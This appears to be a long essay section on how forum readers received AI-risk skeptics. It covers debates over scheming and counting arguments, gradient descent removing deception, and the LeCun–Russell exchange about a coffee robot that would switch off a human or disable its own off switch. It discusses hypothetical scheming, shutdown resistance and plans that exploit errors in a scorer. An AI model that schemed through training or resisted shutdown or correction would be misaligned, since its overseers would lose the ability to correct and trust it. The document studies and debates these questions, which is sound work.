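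The commenter accepted Pope's geometry of the space of minds but denied that it contradicted Yudkowsky, arguing that if minds vary along 40 dimensions and humans differ from each other along only 3 of them, humans still occupy a small corner of the space. Pope replied that a mind's training data matter much more than its architecture, so systems trained on human writing can come close to human minds in the ways that matter for values and behaviour. He later promised to work through the comments he hadn't answered.

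### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Pope briefly. In his first comment, which began "This is kinda long", he asked for the strongest part of the post so he could test whether it held up. He also wondered why anyone would reply to a simplified, off-the-cuff podcast when he had made the arguments in more detail elsewhere, and suggested that Pope pick one item from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

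Pope had already done that seven months earlier in "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment", a response to item 16 on the list. He remarked that it had drawn less than 5 percent as many comments in those seven months as the new post got in a day.

Pope thought his strongest section was the one on whether current AI systems improve themselves, where he was "pretty sure you're just wrong", but he most wanted a response to the one on evolution. Yudkowsky responded to the first, saying that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him and that he had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope had been thinking of developers who could train a model on its conversations with users. He admitted that the other reading hadn't occurred to him, thanked Yudkowsky and added the clarification to the post, along with an explanation of why he thought Yudkowsky's argument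 was wrong even on that reading.

The post's 357 points show that many readers valued it. Yudkowsky, whom it criticised, answered only one of its many claims in that exchange, by correcting a misreading of what he had meant. He didn't respond to the argument about evolution. His correction was fair, but it was poor evidence about the rest of the post.

Many readers were angry. One found the reply "enraging" and asked why anybody should engage with Yudkowsky's ideas if he would dismiss the people who did. Another objected that he couldn't tell critics to read many long articles and then refuse to read a much shorter piece by a critic who had read them. A reader who had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky for years, and had donated to MIRI, was so disappointed that they slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of doom.

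Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had already debated Christiano and other critics at length, and that he could engage with careful critics without answering every careful criticism. Anyone can reasonably limit the time they give to critics, but this defense is less persuasive here because Pope had written the kind of response Yudkowsky asked for, and it had received little attention.

One participant couldn't see how Yudkowsky's opening comment was good and asked whether people had upvoted it to make it more visible. Another answered that comments by high-karma users start with more points. The comment's score is not available.

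In the same discussion, Turner questioned Yudkowsky's record. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky had mocked people who built a neural network and expected intelligence to emerge because the network was parallel and complicated, like a brain. Turner considered this a serious misprediction and saw similar reasoning in Yudkowsky's current arguments about alignment. Others replied that Yudkowsky had been criticizing the inference from a superficial resemblance to the brain, and hadn't predicted that neural networks would fail. Turner later edited one of his comments to sound less certain about what Yudkowsky had meant.

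### "AI is easy to control"

Pope and Belrose made a more general case in "AI is easy to control" (2023). They argued that developers can inspect and change every number in a network and run as many experiments as they like, which nobody can do with a child or a pet. If a system were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the circuits that produced it could instead improve the system's performance. They also argued that human values shouldn't be hard to teach, since children learn them within a few years. An AI system could therefore learn morality before it became dangerous, and each controllable generation could help control the next.

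No score or vote count for this essay is available on either forum.

A campaigner for a moratorium on AI development wrote a detailed reply on the EA Forum. The campaigner argued that gradient descent changes a system only where a change improves its score. On this argument, a system with a goal unrelated to humans will score well in training if it understands that it must do so to achieve that goal. Gradient descent will then leave the goal unchanged, because changing it would not improve the score. An undated copy of the reply shows 5 points and four comments, one of them an automatic summary.

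This answers only part of the argument. Pope and Belrose thought that plotting would use up capacity, in which case an honest system could score slightly better. In a later debate about scheming, another commenter described one such demand on a deceiver, which has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Whether these demands are large enough for training to eliminate deception is an empirical question, and the campaigner didn't estimate their size.

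The campaigner's other objections were stronger. A developer who can read billions of numbers doesn't necessarily understand what they represent. An AI system may know what humans value without caring about it, a point already raised under Grace's post. And success in supervising systems less capable than humans may be little evidence that humans can supervise more capable ones. Neither Pope nor Belrose is known to have replied to this critique.

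### The counting argument

The pair's next target was narrower. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written a long report on "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training because it has hidden aims and expects good behaviour to serve them. One of the arguments he examined goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
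2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because it behaves well for strategic reasons.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network that generalises must give the right answers to new questions, while one that overfits, meaning that it fits its training examples but fails elsewhere, can give any answers. There are far more ways to overfit, so training should nearly always produce networks that overfit, but in practice it doesn't.

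Their example was a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set of 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers, so the number of functions that get every training problem right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these functions are useless at addition. Yet real networks trained on the problem learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

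Belrose and Pope used an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the useless functions. The experimenters deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Many of them were also close, in their internal numbers, to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data in a region full of solutions that scored below 53 percent.

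They argue that both counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50 percent chance.

In symbols, let S be the schemers that score well and N the non-schemers that score well. The probability of getting a schemer is

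P(schemer) = μ(S) / (μ(S) + μ(N))

where μ measures how likely training is to arrive at each group. The counting argument replaces μ with the number of members in each group. The addition example shows how badly that substitution can fail.

The essay's other main argument was that training is unlikely to give an AI system a "goal slot", a separate part that could hold any goal and that the rest of the system would serve. Someone could defend the counting argument by supposing that such a part exists. Belrose and Pope instead saw attributing a goal to a system as a way of summarising its behaviour, so they thought one should predict its goals from the behaviour in its training data.

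Belrose and Pope also doubted that an explicit objective inside a system would lead to scheming. They imagined a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans, they thought, the planner would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the administrators. Soares's defenders in the argument about faces had also expected heavy search to find a scorer's mistakes, but Belrose and Pope expected those mistakes to produce useless plans rather than cunning ones, at least with a classifier trained on ordinary medical records.

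The EA Forum copy had 84 points on 14 April 2025. The LessWrong score and the vote counts on both forums are not available, but the LessWrong post received at least 188 comments.

### Did the replies meet the rebuttal?

Carlsmith welcomed the essay. He wrote that if the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus, it would be "super good news" and would change his overall estimate of doom. But he denied that the essay had covered all the main arguments, and he preferred a "hazy" version of the counting argument. That version claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

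He compared this to guessing where a man named Bob ate dinner in a place with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others. The count alone seems to make "a Chinese restaurant" worth considering, even if Bob didn't choose at random. If he did choose at random, the probability would be 1,000/1,100, or 91 percent. If he were ten times as likely to pick any given non-Chinese restaurant as any given Chinese one, it would fall to 50 percent, and if he were a hundred times as likely, to 9 percent. The count can be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes, but his tastes can easily outweigh it.

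Belrose and Pope had anticipated the hazy version of the counting argument, and answered that many researchers had once accepted a hazy argument for overfitting too. That is a good reason to distrust the counting argument, but it doesn't show whether the "tastes" of training favor scheming. Belrose thanked Carlsmith for a thoughtful reply but said she didn't have time to answer every point. She proposed that they talk in person, after which she could "report back" some conclusions, but no such report is available.

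Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher known for his work on deceptive AI, was harsher. He thought the essay had "basically no chance" of passing his ideological Turing test, which measures whether someone can state an opponent's view well enough to pass for a believer. He objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and their outputs, when they should have counted the programs that compute them.

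If some data points lie on a line, only one line fits them but countless other functions memorise them, so counting functions favours memorising. But many programs draw the line, because any amount of irrelevant code can be added to the shortest one. If each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n, and simple patterns with short programs get most of the total probability. With programs counted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the parody no longer works.

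Belrose replied that this was no longer indifference, since it built in a strong preference for short programs, and that neural networks aren't random computer programs. Her more important point was that there might understandably be more scheming *functions* than honest ones, but the claim that more of a network's possible *internal settings* produce schemers is a substantive empirical one that could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception was likely, but he defended the style of reasoning. He said he had come to put more hope in experiments than in theory.

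Forum users also disagreed about whom the essay had refuted. Hubinger said he had never believed in counting functions, and a commenter who had seen a draft said he had warned Pope and Turner about this before publication. But in a published talk, Hubinger had said there was essentially only one way for a model to have exactly the right values built in, and many ways to reach the same behaviour by other means. Readers could reasonably take that for a count of functions. Hubinger answered that the talk was informal. Belrose hadn't seen the warnings, and still thought her reading was the most natural one.

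Hubinger's reply therefore rescued one form of the counting argument from the parody without showing that it favours schemers.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to a different step, Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalising as humans want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. He replied that developers choose their designs by measures such as accuracy on test data, and a schemer could do well on all of those. Belrose wasn't convinced that it could, and added that the differences between training and use are usually mild. Kokotajlo expected them to become much larger once AI systems act autonomously and get real opportunities to seize power. His point about schemers was the most direct challenge to the analogy with overfitting, because a network that has merely memorised its training data fails an ordinary test on new examples, whereas a schemer, by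 definition, would try to pass.

The essay's estimate of 0.1 percent also drew complaints. Belrose at first explained it as the chance that spontaneous scheming would end the world. A commenter pointed out that the text gave it as the chance of spontaneous scheming itself. The commenter put the chance of scheming before AI makes humans obsolete at about 25 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if that happens at 30 percent, or roughly 8 percent overall. Pope then confirmed that he meant less than 0.1 percent for spontaneous scheming, "period". When another reader asked for extensive changes, Belrose said that major edits weren't worth her time and that she would rather work on follow-up posts.

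Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify a number that low, which would take positive evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offered some, including evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. They promised a fuller treatment, which Belrose expected to publish within a month or two.

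### Turner's criticism

Turner's own essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), began as a retreat memo inspired by a draft of the essay on counting arguments, which he quoted at length. He agreed that the counting argument provided roughly no evidence for scheming, then described other mistakes he saw in the field. He thought alignment research rested partly on "fundamentally confused ideas". This worried him because activists and researchers were in Washington asking for policies, some of which he thought depended on unsound arguments.

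He objected that nobody had good evidence for raising some of the field's favourite questions, such as whether deceptive AI is the default, whereas the usual complaint was about overconfidence. Carlsmith's defenders could answer that people under selection pressure, such as job applicants and politicians, often misrepresent their motives, and one commenter under the counting essay argued that this was enough to justify considering the hypothesis. The counterargument was that the comparison is too loose unless AI training and human ambition share some mechanism.

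Another reply was that the counting argument starts from systems already capable of effective deception, so it doesn't matter that most possible systems would be bad at deceiving people. This is a fair defence of the argument's logic, but it doesn't show how often training will produce such a system. No dated score or vote count for Turner's essay is available.

A later LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, cites these essays by Turner and by Belrose and Pope before restating the argument they attacked.

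### What the writers said about their reception

Pope described his treatment most clearly in 2023, when he remarked, with a shrug, that his earlier, more careful post had received less than 5 percent as many comments as his reply to the podcast got in a day. A commenter who seemed to speak for the site's team, since they mentioned what "we" had done about the problem, replied that people enjoy picking apart off-the-cuff presentations and that many long threads grow out of irritation and misunderstanding. If so, the number of comments is a poor measure of how seriously readers took either post.

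Apart from thanking Carlsmith, Belrose commented in 2024 on the arguments rather than on her treatment. Turner thanked people at the retreat for dozens of interesting conversations and comments on his memo. None of these statements is a complaint about downvotes. The complaints were about Yudkowsky's manner and came mostly from other readers on Pope's behalf.

No statements by the three about their reception are available from 2025 or 2026. The newest post in an October 2026 copy of Pope's LessWrong profile appears to be the February 2024 essay on counting arguments, and the promised sequel isn't among the posts shown. This suggests he had stopped publishing posts there, though he may still have been commenting. The profile doesn't show why he would have stopped.

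## Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, discussed in their absence

Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two of the best-known academics who doubt that AI threatens human existence, mostly reached LessWrong through other people's posts, whereas Pope, Belrose and Turner could answer their critics in the comments. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and led AI research at Facebook. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. When a member posts an academic's argument, that member gets the karma. Readers may upvote the post because they find the argument convincing, are grateful for the transcript, or think it shows how weak the skeptics' case is.

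The best-documented case is *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, which Ben Pace of the LessWrong team posted on 4 October 2019. The post is almost entirely a transcript of a Facebook thread. Pace added a short introduction praising the participants and offered to make changes if any of them asked. The post had 221 points and 61 comments in a 24 April 2026 copy of LessWrong's page on *Instrumental convergence*. No vote count is available.

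The thread had begun on 26 September, when LeCun linked to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, humans got that drive from evolution, which machines never went through.

### The robot and the coffee

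Elliot Olds, a reader of LeCun's post, objected that an AI system wouldn't need a drive to dominate. If someone told it to make as much money as possible on the stock market, it would resist being shut down, because it can't make money while it is off. This is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Olds complained that LeCun had often told people not to worry about AI without ever addressing this argument.

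Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, offered a tiny example. He described it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would otherwise interfere with probability p, then

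expected reward if the robot leaves the human alone = 1 − p

expected reward if the robot presses the button = 1

Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, provided the robot loses nothing by doing so. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to press it. He said nobody could "address" this point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a robot with that reward. Even the forum's page on instrumental convergence describes it only as a default, and says an agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might gather only the resources it needs. But somebody would have to design such an agent, and if the design failed, the agent would by default gather more than it needs. LeCun and Russell mostly disagreed about how hard that design would be.

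### LeCun's answers and Russell's rejoinder

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Nobody but a fool would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms later, when the machine did something bad that they hadn't foreseen.
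4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. That is true, but why would anyone leave out the brakes?

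The coffee robot shows what a safeguard term can do. Suppose the human would switch the robot off 1 percent of the time, the robot could disable its own off switch, and the designers add a penalty of 1 for harming the human.

| What the robot does | Expected reward, original objective | Expected reward, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the human | 1 | 0 |
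| Disables its own off switch | 1 | 1 |

The penalty deters the act it covers, but the robot now prefers to disable the switch. Zador had unintentionally suggested this option when he argued that killing humans would rarely be the best plan, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as easily put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that the field was trying to prevent this too. The designers can also penalise disabling the switch, but the robot may then find a third way. The forum's page calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

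LeCun's third answer is the natural response, because designers who can keep correcting an objective don't have to foresee everything. He thought machines would be easier to correct than people, since engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education shape human objectives only from outside. But a robot that expects to fetch less coffee after a correction has the same reason to prevent the correction as it had to prevent the shutdown.

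LeCun gave Facebook as an example of successful correction, saying it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the example supported his own argument, because Facebook's platform wasn't especially clever but was very powerful, and its owners had still given it the wrong objective. He saw fossil-fuel companies similarly, as profit maximisers that had outwitted everyone else over climate change. He proposed building machines that, instead of pursuing a fixed objective, are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

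The Facebook example supports both of them, since the company chose a bad objective and then changed it. Bengio raised the more important question of whether people will always have time to make the change. He wrote that as organisations and machines become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and society gets less warning. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem and that Russell wasn't.

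LeCun also proposed using powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other powerful systems, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work. Three years later, readers of Grace's post discussed many of the same points when they argued about faces.

By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed that designing objectives is hard. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that designers must be able to update it. He still didn't believe that people would accidentally build something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He added that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines.

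### How members read the debate

The moderators curated Pace's post. In their notice, they called it a real conversation and said it was particularly valuable for LessWrong to engage with outside perspectives like these.

Some members found it painful. One commented "[internal screaming intensifies]" and wanted to make the participants read a book about metaphor. The comment also appeared on the Alignment Forum until the team removed it there. A team member explained that he wanted the forum to be useful to everybody relevant to alignment, and that an objection to someone's whole way of reasoning can easily look like an unfair attack on an outsider. The commenter agreed. Another member thought the removal was wise but admitted to screaming internally too. This member had come to find the ideas in LessWrong's core essays obvious, and then saw highly intelligent people make what looked like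 "obvious" mistakes.

One commenter complained more specifically that LeCun had never said how to avoid giving a machine a bad objective. The commenter thought he had only repeated, with more emphasis, that sensible people would do it right. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody had said how to build a superhuman machine either. From LeCun's point of view, designing its safeguards now might be like designing a nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics.

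One member took LeCun's five answers more seriously than most and matched each to existing work on AI safety, including research on machines with limited tasks, objectives that people can correct, physical confinement and AI systems that police other AI systems. But the member thought each was harder than it looked, and was sorry that LeCun was discouraging people from working on them. Someone asked whether he was discouraging all such work or only a safety movement separate from mainstream AI research. Other users downvoted the question heavily. A third user didn't see why and gave it a strong upvote to compensate, and one of the downvoters then explained that they had found it confusing. The question's score is not available.

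The most sympathetic reading was that LeCun's position came from his habits as an engineer. In this reading, he believes AI advances when people tinker, fix problems as they appear and work out the theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory before the dangerous problems arrive, and each has seen his own approach work. Another commenter went further and said LeCun's greater success in AI research this century was a reason to trust his intuitions about how research progresses. But the commenter feared that these intuitions might be right for building AI and wrong for making it safe, and that someone who had spent little time on safety wouldn't notice the difference.

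This interpretation is fairer to LeCun than the idea that he had overlooked something obvious. It also shows that he and Russell would have to settle whether people will be able to fix the first serious failure, since tinkering depends on surviving one's mistakes.

A commenter also criticized Russell, who had asked Zador whether 2 + 2 would stop being 4 if one of the 2s were a 3, and had joked that the National Rifle Association would approve of Zador's defensive robots. The commenter thought these "zingers" could easily have derailed the debate, and credited Bengio, who was not a LessWrong regular, with keeping it going. LeCun complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*.

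LeCun may have known about the discussion, since one commenter reported that LeCun had shared the page on Facebook. The argument continued there with skeptics present, including what the commenter called an interesting exchange between Zador and Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member.

### A member's defence of LeCun

Three weeks after Pace's post, a member published *Fetch The Coffee!*, an attempt to develop LeCun's reply into a stronger argument. The member thought Russell's example conflated two very different machines.

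The first is a "Javan Roomba", a wheeled cup holder whose programmers have decided in advance what coffee is and how to deliver it. It might spill hot coffee on someone's ankle, but it can't plot against anyone. The second, the "Promethean Servant", can fetch coffee, ask a colleague about a meeting or look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease without special training for any of them. It has to work out for itself whose coffee the speaker means, that a photograph of coffee won't do, and that it shouldn't travel by way of Timbuktu. The author asked why a machine that got all of this right would still think it had succeeded if it killed somebody on the way. Perhaps, then, it is hard to build general intelligence without at least some safeguards coming with it.

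One reply compared LeCun to someone with a proof that typing random characters into a certain computer will probably make it explode. This person says nobody would be dumb enough to type random characters, then cheerfully starts typing a paper. Someone else answered that LeCun presumably thinks nearly all typing is harmless and only a narrow range of stupid inputs is dangerous. The two sides disagree about how common dangerous objectives are, and both are guessing.

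Another commenter argued that the Servant's real objective is to satisfy requests, and that understanding coffee doesn't make that objective safe. The Servant might explain its coffee plans perfectly while using the basement to breed a new race of beings whose requests were easier to satisfy. The author conceded that the commenter had good points, but said that if the argument now depended on subtle questions about language, competence and correction, Russell shouldn't call it trivial or his opponents stupid.

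The post had 7 points on 26 August 2026. Pace's transcript had 221 that April, but it also had famous participants and a place on the mailing list, so the difference doesn't show that voters disliked the defence of LeCun. The replies were long and civil, but few people probably saw the best case any member made for LeCun's position at the time.

### Turner's review

The debate came up again in LessWrong's review of posts from 2019. Bensinger nominated it, although he didn't think it stood up well on its own. He thought it could help people who already knew the field see why the field wasn't converging on safety, and help orient newcomers. Another reviewer had found it useful for understanding experts who expect alignment to be easy.

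Turner, who later attacked several arguments for AI risk, opposed including it. In a review dated 12 January 2021, he called the debate historically important but "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he didn't think anybody had significantly changed their mind, and he feared the debate would disorient newcomers.

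His main complaint was that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. They should have fixed an environment M and a probability distribution D over the objectives R that a machine might have, and then argued about

P(seeking power is optimal in M), with R drawn from D

Readers more interested in what training produces can replace "is optimal" with "is what the machine learns to do". In these terms, Russell's coffee robot example shows that the probability isn't zero. LeCun's point about safeguards is a claim about D, since developers will choose objectives carefully rather than at random. Neither Russell nor LeCun had estimated the probability.

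Turner ended with a joke at the expense of one of LeCun's arguments. LeCun had claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate each other. When a reader asked what was wrong with that, Turner said LeCun was claiming too much from one example, but then worked out a better version. Some fairly intelligent animals seek power and others don't, so a designer can presumably build an agent that doesn't. Since developers will be trying to do that, why expect them to end up with one that does? He decided he wouldn't single the argument out for such strong ridicule again. Another reader objected that male orangutans do fight, sometimes to the death.

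Turner's own work on when power-seeking is optimal was up for the same review, and he thought it supplied the formal grounding the debate lacked. He also said he would wait until his arguments had passed peer review before sending them to LeCun and the others. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant LeCun might not see the forum's most technical answer to him for some time.

On 24 April 2026 Turner's review had 40 points and one comment. According to the *2019 Review* results, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and the debate wasn't among the top 15 in the ranking by users with at least 1,000 karma. The debate's total is not available. The organisers found little correlation between review results and karma, so it wasn't unusual for a popular post to finish lower. Pace couldn't imagine the debate in the book of the year's best posts. He said that if people voted it in, he would have to track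 down the participants and ask their permission.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

LeCun thought that people could control human-level AI. Mitchell's doubts were mainly about whether it was anywhere near. In "Why AI is Harder Than We Think" (2021) she tried to explain why AI researchers had so often been overconfident, and named four fallacies:

- *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* People treat a program that wins at chess as a first step toward general intelligence, when the remaining steps may be of a different kind.
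- *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Much of what humans do without thinking, such as walking through a crowd, has been harder for machines than chess.
- *Wishful mnemonics.* Researchers describe programs with words like "understand" and "learn", and then credit the programs with what those words mean for people.
- *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Human thinking may depend on having a body and emotions, so matching the brain's computing power may not be enough.

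The fourth bears most directly on the basic case. If a mind's intelligence can't be separated from its emotions and social understanding, then a brilliant machine that stupidly pursues one bad goal may be harder to build than that case assumes. The other three are mostly reasons to expect advanced AI to take a long time, which could delay the danger without reducing it.

The paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and language models have since learned to write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems. A LessWrong reviewer found the paper flawed but valuable, a mild verdict for a forum where many people expected advanced AI soon. No score is available to show how many readers agreed with the reviewer.

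### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 LeCun and Mitchell argued together in the Munk Debate, a Canadian public event, against the statement that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio, who had been the moderate voice on Facebook, argued for it alongside the physicist Max Tegmark. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the statement and 33 percent against, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun*, a member's post about the event. Ninety-two percent of the audience said they might change their minds.

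The final vote put the opposition at 39 percent, a gain of 6 points for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system had apparently broken down, and the organisers collected the votes by email afterwards. Outsiders didn't know how many people had replied. With 100 replies, chance alone could easily produce a 6-point change. Such a change would exceed twice the standard error only with about 250 replies or more, and even then the people who replied might not have been typical. The member who wrote the post also counted the raised hands of people sitting behind the stage in the video and got nearly a tie.

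The same member had not taken LeCun or Mitchell very seriously before and thought their arguments were clearly far weaker, but admitted that they had come across as quite convincing. In the comments, the member attributed to both the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be beneficial because of its intelligence. The member believed Mitchell had said, "It would know what we want", and answered with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system can have almost any goal. Another commenter noticed that Mitchell might have meant either that a machine could work out human wishes for itself or only that it wouldn't take an instruction absurdly literally. Mitchell wasn't there to clarify which she meant or to confirm the wording.

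A defender of LeCun in that thread put the risk at no more than about 0.01 percent and quoted a philosophical analysis of instrumental convergence. In that analysis, a superintelligent agent with random desires is "biased" toward a choice if it has a probability above 1/N of making it, where N is the number of choices. Such a choice can still be very unlikely. If there are a million options and the agent is ten times as likely as average to pick one, the probability is only 1 in 100,000. The member who had started the thread replied that self-preservation would be useful in any realistic situation, however many options there were. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the machine would go on to attack humans, which the defender had denied. Elsewhere in the thread, the same member agreed with LeCun that people shouldn't be stupid enough to build an AI they can't control, but wasn't sure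 that humanity, including Meta, could be trusted to hold back.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the most careful post-mortem, *Munk AI debate*. He was firmly on Bengio and Tegmark's side, but hoped that skeptics would find the post interesting and "not-too-annoying". He began with ways all four speakers had talked past each other. For example, LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, and his opponents said people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. A bystander can say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, has to think about the danger all the time.

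He also complained that the speakers kept drifting into policy and into how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The two skeptics hardly agreed on timing. As Byrnes understood them, LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through large language models. Mitchell thought that language models and LeCun's own research programme would both fall short, and that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Another member, in a post-mortem titled *Munk Debate on AI*, regretted this pairing and would have preferred a second skeptic who believed that advanced AI could easily be made safe and could explain how. This member also took seriously the idea that an empirical approach, improving safety step by step, might be the most realistic.

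Byrnes listed the points he would have to convince Mitchell of. The first was that nobody should be 99 percent sure that the field is more than 30 years from a given achievement. Thirty years earlier, deep learning had been a backwater, and by 2023 people were working on every ingredient that skeptics said was missing, from causal reasoning to embodiment. The second was that 30 years is still the foreseeable future, as anyone planning for climate change or retirement would agree. The third, already raised under Grace's post, was that a machine could know murder is wrong without having any motive to avoid it. Finally, he thought people could take a danger seriously without a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, nobody could calculate the probability that the aliens would wipe us out, but nobody would call it negligible.

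The first point is strong, and as Byrnes himself said, it applies equally to people who are sure that AI will arrive soon. The alien fleet is less helpful, because everyone in the story can already see the ships, while Mitchell disputed whether anything comparable is on its way. A commenter objected similarly to Byrnes's comparison with a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123. The commenter wrote that several independent space agencies could publish their calculations about a meteor, but no groups of comparable standing and independence existed to do the same for AI timelines.

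Other commenters were harder on the skeptics. One calculated that even a 0.0001 percent chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Anyone who says all will be well therefore has the heavier burden of proof, this commenter argued, adding that someone who expects AI to revolutionise the world but denies that it could be correspondingly dangerous is "just not a serious person". Another replied that if such tiny probabilities matter that much, they can justify all sorts of strange conclusions.

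Mitchell had also said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes thought that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, and that the argument assumes the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute. A commenter replied that attention is limited and priorities matter. Byrnes agreed that priorities matter, but he didn't have the impression that Mitchell was sincerely trying to compare causes. He was guessing at her motives, and nobody on the forum was in a position to correct him.

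### LeCun's design for a safe machine

By the time of the Munk Debate, LeCun had published the kind of design that he had said was missing in 2019. His paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) describes a machine that plans. One part proposes actions, a "world model" predicts what they would lead to, and a cost module scores the predicted results. The machine then acts on the plan with the lowest total cost. For a predicted state s, the cost is

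C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is an intrinsic cost the engineers build in, somewhat like pain or hunger. TC is a trainable cost that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The safeguard terms LeCun had recommended on Facebook would belong in the cost module. In 2019 he had already said that autonomous machines would need a trainable part in their objective so that people could teach them to behave.

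Members had begun discussing what the paper meant for safety by July 2022. In the title of a separate post, Byrnes wrote that the design "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". In his account of the Munk Debate, he called this the main reason he and LeCun disagreed. LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to make a subservient human-level AI, while Byrnes thinks the same design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". Byrnes expected that if he could convince LeCun of this, LeCun would drop many of his other arguments. For instance, LeCun says that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, but that won't work if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that stays on the good people's side.

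The design has the feature that worried Soares's defenders in the argument about faces. It searches for the plan that scores best, so it could exploit errors in the cost module. LeCun can reply that engineers will find such errors while the machines are still weak, which is where his argument with Russell ended. The new argument is still better than the one in 2019, because members now have a specific design to criticise.

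Not all technical readers were hostile to LeCun's approach. In the comments on the 2019 debate, one suggested that the kind of AI he favoured might be unusually easy to align, and that this might partly explain why he worried so little.

### Other academic skeptics

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, was heard more directly. Michaël Trazzi interviewed him about his skepticism for a podcast and posted the result on LessWrong on 14 June 2022. Byrnes wrote a response to Richards as well. In a copy of LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism* from 2 February 2026, Trazzi's post had 41 points and 12 comments. The EA Forum version had 63 points on 26 August 2026. These scores are modest but clearly positive, and they reflect the reception of Trazzi as much as of Richards.

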